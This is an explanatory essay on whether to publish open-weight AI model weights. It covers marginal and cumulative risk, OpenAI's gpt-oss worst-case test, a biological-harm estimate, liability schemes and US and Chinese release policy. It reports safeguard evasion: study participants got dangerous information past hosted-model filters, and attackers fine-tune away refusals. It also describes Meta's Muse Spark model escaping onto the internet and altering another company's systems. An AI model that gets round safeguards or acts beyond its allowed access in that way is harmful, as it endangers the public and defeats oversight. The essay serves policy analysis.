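Neither trial compared open-weight models with hosted ones. Hong and colleagues provided hosted frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and blocked models from other companies. But they had the separate safety filters switched off, which made the conditions closer to those of an open-weight model. The models that Zhang and colleagues name are also hosted, though their participants could use a range of others.

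In Zhang and colleagues' study, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous information despite the safeguards. If the safeguards on hosted models are that easy to get past, publishing the weights of an equally capable model gives users like these little extra help. Better safeguards on hosted models would increase the marginal risk of open-weight ones, because attackers would have more reason to switch to them.

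### OpenAI's test before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity. They compared it with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a hosted OpenAI model. For the biology tests, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what someone might get by evading its safeguards.

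On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and scored lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, the two models performed about equally on average, and gpt-oss scored roughly three to five points above DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, though often by a small margin. In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3. According to OpenAI's model card, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. The company concluded that the release might add slightly to biological capabilities but would not substantially advance what was already available.

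Testing a fine-tuned version of gpt-oss is much better than checking whether the released version refuses harmful requests. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do and overstated what gpt-oss added. But they might not have brought out everything gpt-oss could do, and most of their tests used harmless questions as substitutes for dangerous work.

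Comparing a new model with the open-weight models already available can miss risk that builds up over several releases, however good the testing is. Suppose each new model scores three points above the best public one. Each release looks like a small step, but after five of them the best public model is 15 points better, and nobody can withdraw any of the five. Once OpenAI published gpt-oss, it became part of the baseline for the next developer's comparison.

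Wallace and colleagues recognised this and recommended considering absolute risk as well. OpenAI's own decision also relied on a fixed threshold of whether the model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. Shevlane and Dafoe had suggested another remedy in 2020, which was for researchers to disregard the excuse that someone else would soon publish the same thing and ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. That rule is sensible for a field that can coordinate, but a single developer who holds back may prevent very little if its competitors publish.

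### Greenblatt's estimate

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. Soon after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated in his essay *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* that releasing open-weight models with that ability would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This figure is an average over possible outcomes, most with few deaths and a few with millions.

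Most of the estimate comes from pandemics. Greenblatt put the death toll of COVID-19 at about 30 million and thought that such models would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.3 points, or some chance of a pandemic much worse than COVID-19. Greenblatt stressed that the figure was very uncertain, though he understood it to be close to what relevant experts believed.

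The added danger depends especially on how many people would attempt a biological attack with at least some competence. Mouton and colleagues cite a database in which only 36 of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years involved a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. This record suggests that few people intend such attacks, but they may have been rare partly because they were difficult, and a capable model could make them easier. Greenblatt also feared that one widely reported attack could inspire others.

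His comparison is with a world in which nobody publishes such models and hosted ones have strong safeguards against helping with biological weapons. He acknowledged that several capable hosted models lacked such safeguards at the time. Where those safeguards are missing, publishing weights accounts for fewer of the deaths. He also thought that better screening of orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of capability.

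Greenblatt nevertheless did not want the people most worried about AI takeover to campaign against releasing these models. He put the chance of a takeover at roughly 30 per cent and thought open weights could reduce it, because researchers outside the companies could study and modify capable models and the public would become more aware of what AI can do. Even a small reduction in a risk that large could outweigh 100,000 deaths a year. But he called those deaths "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit, and he declined to advocate release either. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could greatly speed up AI research or survive and spread on their own.

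The benefit to safety research is at least as hard to estimate as the harm. One reader replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models and mostly worked with small ones, which developers could publish at less risk. Greenblatt agreed that the value was uncertain but predicted that researchers would use bigger models over time. His conclusion also depends on his high estimate of takeover risk. Without the benefit to safety research, he thought releasing models at this level would do more harm than good.

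### Documented harm and the shrinking gap

The clearest documented harm from open-weight models involves sexual images of people made without their consent. People were making such images long before these models existed, with Photoshop and later with simpler AI tools. One bot on the messaging service Telegram produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Kapoor and colleagues found that open image models still added considerable risk. Users can fine-tune them to depict a particular person, and people with little skill can use the fine-tuned model once someone shares it. Many of these models run on a laptop or phone, without the guardrails that a hosted service can enforce. Kapoor and colleagues cite several incidents that caused "clear, demonstrated harm".

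Seger and colleagues report that people have also used foundation models to generate child sexual abuse material. Kapoor and colleagues warn that the volume of synthetic material could overwhelm law enforcement. They accept that better safeguards in future image models would not stop people from misusing the ones already released, and instead favor action against models tailored to produce this material and against distribution of the images.

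The evidence from abusive images strongly supports part of the argument about weights, and it comes from the argument's critics. But it can't be used to judge how likely a biological attack is, because advice about a pathogen becomes dangerous only if someone can carry it out, whereas an abusive image is harmful as soon as someone makes it.

A hosted model's safeguards can keep an ability out of reach only until an open-weight model matches it. In biology the gap has sometimes been shorter than the six to twelve months that Casper and colleagues cited. For example, the altered gpt-oss roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests less than four months after OpenAI released o3. Even with a twelve-month lag, open-weight models would have caught up by mid-2026 with the hosted models that helped the novices in Zhang and colleagues' study.

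## What the researchers recommend and what has been adopted

Researchers who agree that publishing a model's weights can't be undone still disagree about what to do. Seger and colleagues ended their 2023 paper with five recommendations, none of which is a general ban. They recommended that developers and governments accept that some highly capable models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. Before publishing a model, a developer should assess its risks rigorously and let testers fine-tune it to learn what a misuser could turn it into. The developer should also consider why it wants to publish and whether a safer route would achieve the same goals. Standards bodies, developers and open-source communities should work out together which components of a model can be published, and when. Governments should enforce these measures where the stakes are high enough, because companies may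 not act voluntarily or may pick friendly assessors.

The authors named licensing, fines and liability law as possible ways to enforce their recommendations but declined to choose among them. They also set no threshold for "too risky". They summed up their approach as "make open-source decisions with care". A developer confident in its own risk assessments could follow that advice and still publish everything.

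### Substitutes for openness

Seger and colleagues considered three benefits of openness: evaluation by outsiders, faster progress, and wider control over AI. When a developer keeps its weights private, how much people lose depends on whether the safer ways to get these benefits work.

A developer can get outside evaluation by widening access to a hosted model in stages and watching how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. If it has to add many safeguards during this process, publication would probably lead to misuse, since users could remove them. The developer can also bring in auditors, or reward members of the public who report safety failures. OpenAI offered $20,000 worth of API use as prizes for such reports on ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but few revealed problems that its own testers had missed.

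The researchers admit that these substitutes fall short. Competitors may take customers during a staged release, and people who would benefit from the model have to wait. A developer that chooses its own auditors can choose lenient ones. Outsiders without full access will find fewer faults. Some tests require the weights themselves. A developer can let selected researchers download them, but those copies may leak, as happened with Meta's first LLaMA.

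People who study a model's internal workings need full or nearly full access to it. In 2023, Seger and colleagues thought that publishing the largest models would not yet help these researchers much, because their methods did not work on models that large. But Casper and colleagues, including Seger, have since credited the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research on a near-frontier model possible. A company that grants access case by case can also influence what outsiders study, so the 2023 paper proposed an independent body to decide who gets access.

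The most ambitious proposals are those for spreading control. They include citizens' assemblies on major decisions, democratically chosen oversight boards, and a "golden share" that can outvote all other shares, held by a trust whose governing committee represents the public. These would give people a say in what a company does, but not a model of their own. In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer describes East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Supervised access to a hosted model could not replace this, because it requires a connection. However, Seger and colleagues did not want to hold back models that fit on a phone, and uses like this one could continue if governments restricted only the most capable models.

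### Making the developer pay

Gopal and colleagues proposed a narrower law with a much stronger incentive. They took the idea from nuclear power, where a plant's owner must pay for the damage it causes regardless of fault.

Lawmakers would first define a catastrophe by the number of deaths, the economic damage or both, perhaps as a fraction of the toll of COVID-19. If a developer published its model's weights, released them by accident, or lost them to an employee or an outside thief, it would be liable if the model then contributed to a catastrophe, whoever caused it. The catastrophe would have to be foreseeable, with evidence that the risk was known. Lawmakers could also cap the liability, as the US Price-Anderson Act does for nuclear accidents.

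Developers would have to insure themselves against this liability and would face severe criminal penalties if they did not. Premiums would depend on the model's capabilities. A model with no feasible path to a catastrophe would add nothing to the cost, while one with strong biological abilities might be very expensive to publish. Insurers would charge less when they were less uncertain about the risk, which would give developers a reason to hire the best outside evaluators without lawmakers having to specify the tests.

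Suppose a company publishes a model, a stranger removes its refusals and posts the result under a false name, and a terrorist uses that version to start a pandemic. Gopal and colleagues thought that under the European Union's AI Act, as proposed in 2023, the stranger would probably be liable rather than the company. The victims would have to find the stranger, and could never recover such losses from one person. The company might be liable under existing negligence law, but Seger and colleagues warn that causation is hard to prove when a malicious actor intervenes. Under the insurance scheme, victims could claim against the company without knowing who altered the model.

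They would still have to show that this model contributed. If the terrorist ran it on a private computer, the company would have no record of the conversations. A court would also need a way to divide the damages among developers if the terrorist had used several models.

Insurers would also struggle to set the premium, because they would have no past cases and only a few studies of uplift to work from. Damage on the scale of COVID-19 would exceed what any AI company or insurer could pay, so the scheme would do more to discourage dangerous releases than to compensate victims. It would also leave out everything below the threshold, including sexual images made without consent. Since it covers only weights that have left a company's control, a company whose hosted model helped a terrorist would owe nothing under it.

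### Testing and technical safeguards

No insurer yet demands such tests, and few developers run the ones that researchers recommend. In May 2026, RAND published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues. They argued that developers' existing evaluation practices, largely designed for hosted models, miss risks specific to open-weight ones, and they proposed four practices to fill the gap. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. Only one family met all four practices, and most met none. A demanding standard does not easily explain why most met none, though it could explain why so few met all four.

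Other researchers have concentrated on making publication safer. Casper, who also co-wrote the RAND paper, and his colleagues set out 16 unsolved technical problems, from filtering training data to tracing models after release. They want developers to be open about their methods and evaluations as well as their weights. Two of the co-authors, Dan Hendrycks and Steven Basart, work at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). By signing the agenda, they supported this research but did not commit CAIS to a position on release. Readers can't tell from it whether either man would restrict release, because it deliberately leaves governance aside.

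Seger signed as a researcher at Demos, a British think tank. Casper and colleagues based their categories partly on work she published in 2024. That work covers the same technical measures, as well as customer checks, incident reporting, the withdrawal of hazardous models and ways to speed up the development of beneficial open-weight models. The emphasis has shifted since the 2023 paper she co-wrote, which gave more space to alternatives to publication but also called model sharing valuable in most cases.

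### Concentrated power and Chinese competition

If developers stop publishing their best models, a few companies may end up controlling the most capable AI. According to NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in open weights because it sells processors to people who run their own models, but the worry about dependence is reasonable.

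On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not verify every user's nationality in real time, so it abruptly disabled both models for all customers. The power to recall a model is a safeguard against misuse, but here it also cut off people who had done nothing wrong and who would have kept access to an open-weight model running on their own hardware.

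Seger and colleagues reply that publishing weights spreads power less than people assume. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the company that publishes one still makes the most important design choices. It can also adopt outsiders' improvements and recruit people who already know its tools. They would rather have democratic governments regulate these companies, though they concede that a company might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage. Seger and colleagues show that open weights are not enough to spread power, but they don't show that power would stay as widely spread without them.

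Competition from China is another difficulty, because restraint in one country achieves less if developers elsewhere keep publishing. In early December 2026, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 93 days behind the best proprietary models on benchmark scores, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China and would instead steer other countries towards Chinese models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) says Chinese developers are already the global default for open weights and proposes a legal safe harbour for American ones. A safe harbour normally protects companies from liability if they meet certain conditions, so this proposal would run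 counter to Gopal and colleagues' scheme.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but would outlaw any model, Chinese or American, that failed a safety review. He argues that users depend on download sites such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, and that American law can reach both. He expects that some people would still break the law, as some do with gun laws, but that ordinary companies would avoid a banned model. He recommends cooperating with China on facilities beyond the reach of American law, and he thinks the United States would have more leverage if all models had to pass its reviews before entering its market.

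He underestimates how easily a determined person could avoid those companies. LLaMA spread by torrent, and many people run models on their own machines. But the largest models need far more computing power than most people have at home, so rules for cloud companies could be a serious obstacle to misusing those models.

### What the US government has done

The US government has so far chosen not to restrict open-weight models. In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president, recommended that the government monitor the models for risks instead of restricting them immediately. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

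Export controls have mostly not covered open weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a rule from January 2025 that controlled the export of advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The exclusion made practical sense because a government gains little by refusing a company permission to send a file abroad when anyone there can already download it. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right chokepoints. The June order took effect at once because Anthropic ran the models on servers it controlled. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) calls for abandoning export controls that miss their aims and impose serious costs.

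The government's newest safeguard would also exempt open-weight models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). In June 2026, President Trump signed an order giving the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release, and on 4 August the White House showed technology companies its plan for testing them. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cited people familiar with the plan in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), reporting that it covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability and that companies submit them voluntarily. It also reported that an exempt open-weight model could face review later if its capabilities jumped.

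Outsiders cannot check these terms because the White House had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objected that the large companies had read the rules while open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. Open models escape the review, but their developers have little say in rules that may later apply to them.

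If the reports are right, the exemption reverses what Seger and colleagues recommended, because the government tests models that a developer could still withdraw but not those that nobody can withdraw. The exemption is partly defensible because the best closed models are still ahead of the open ones, so a review of the most capable systems would naturally start with the closed ones. But a review triggered by a jump in capability might come after a model's weights are published, when it could influence only the next release.

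MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new industry group, the Little Tech Association. His best example against the exemption is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during security testing through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no sense in testing it less thoroughly just because anyone will be able to download it.

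Some opponents call such tests pointless because someone who wants to misuse the model can remove the safeguards the testers approved. MacCarthy answers that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too. Developers can answer the objection more directly by testing the model after removing its safeguards, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss.

### Release rules from a Chinese developer

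Z.AI has accepted much of the argument about irreversibility. In the framework it wrote with Concordia AI and released in November 2026, Tse and colleagues call open-weight release "one-directional", and therefore want action to begin at a lower capability level than for a hosted model. They would judge a model by the most a well-resourced misuser could get out of it through fine-tuning, and weigh that against how well society could withstand the harm, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

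The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may publish a green model if the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. The developer should release a yellow model in stages, give access only to vetted researchers, or host the model while evaluating the weights. It should suspend the release of a red model. If a model turns red after publication, the developer has to rely on others to limit the damage. Tse and colleagues also recommend periodically reviewing whether small increases in risk have added up over several releases.

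Z.AI followed a similar course with GLM-5.3. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is close to the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended, and it counts against the assumption that Chinese developers will publish whatever they build as soon as they can. But Z.AI still published the weights, and one company's practice is little evidence of what its competitors will do.

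The lower triggers also have no numerical thresholds. Tse and colleagues ask developers to reach a "holistic judgment" about each model and expect different developers to reach different conclusions about the same model.
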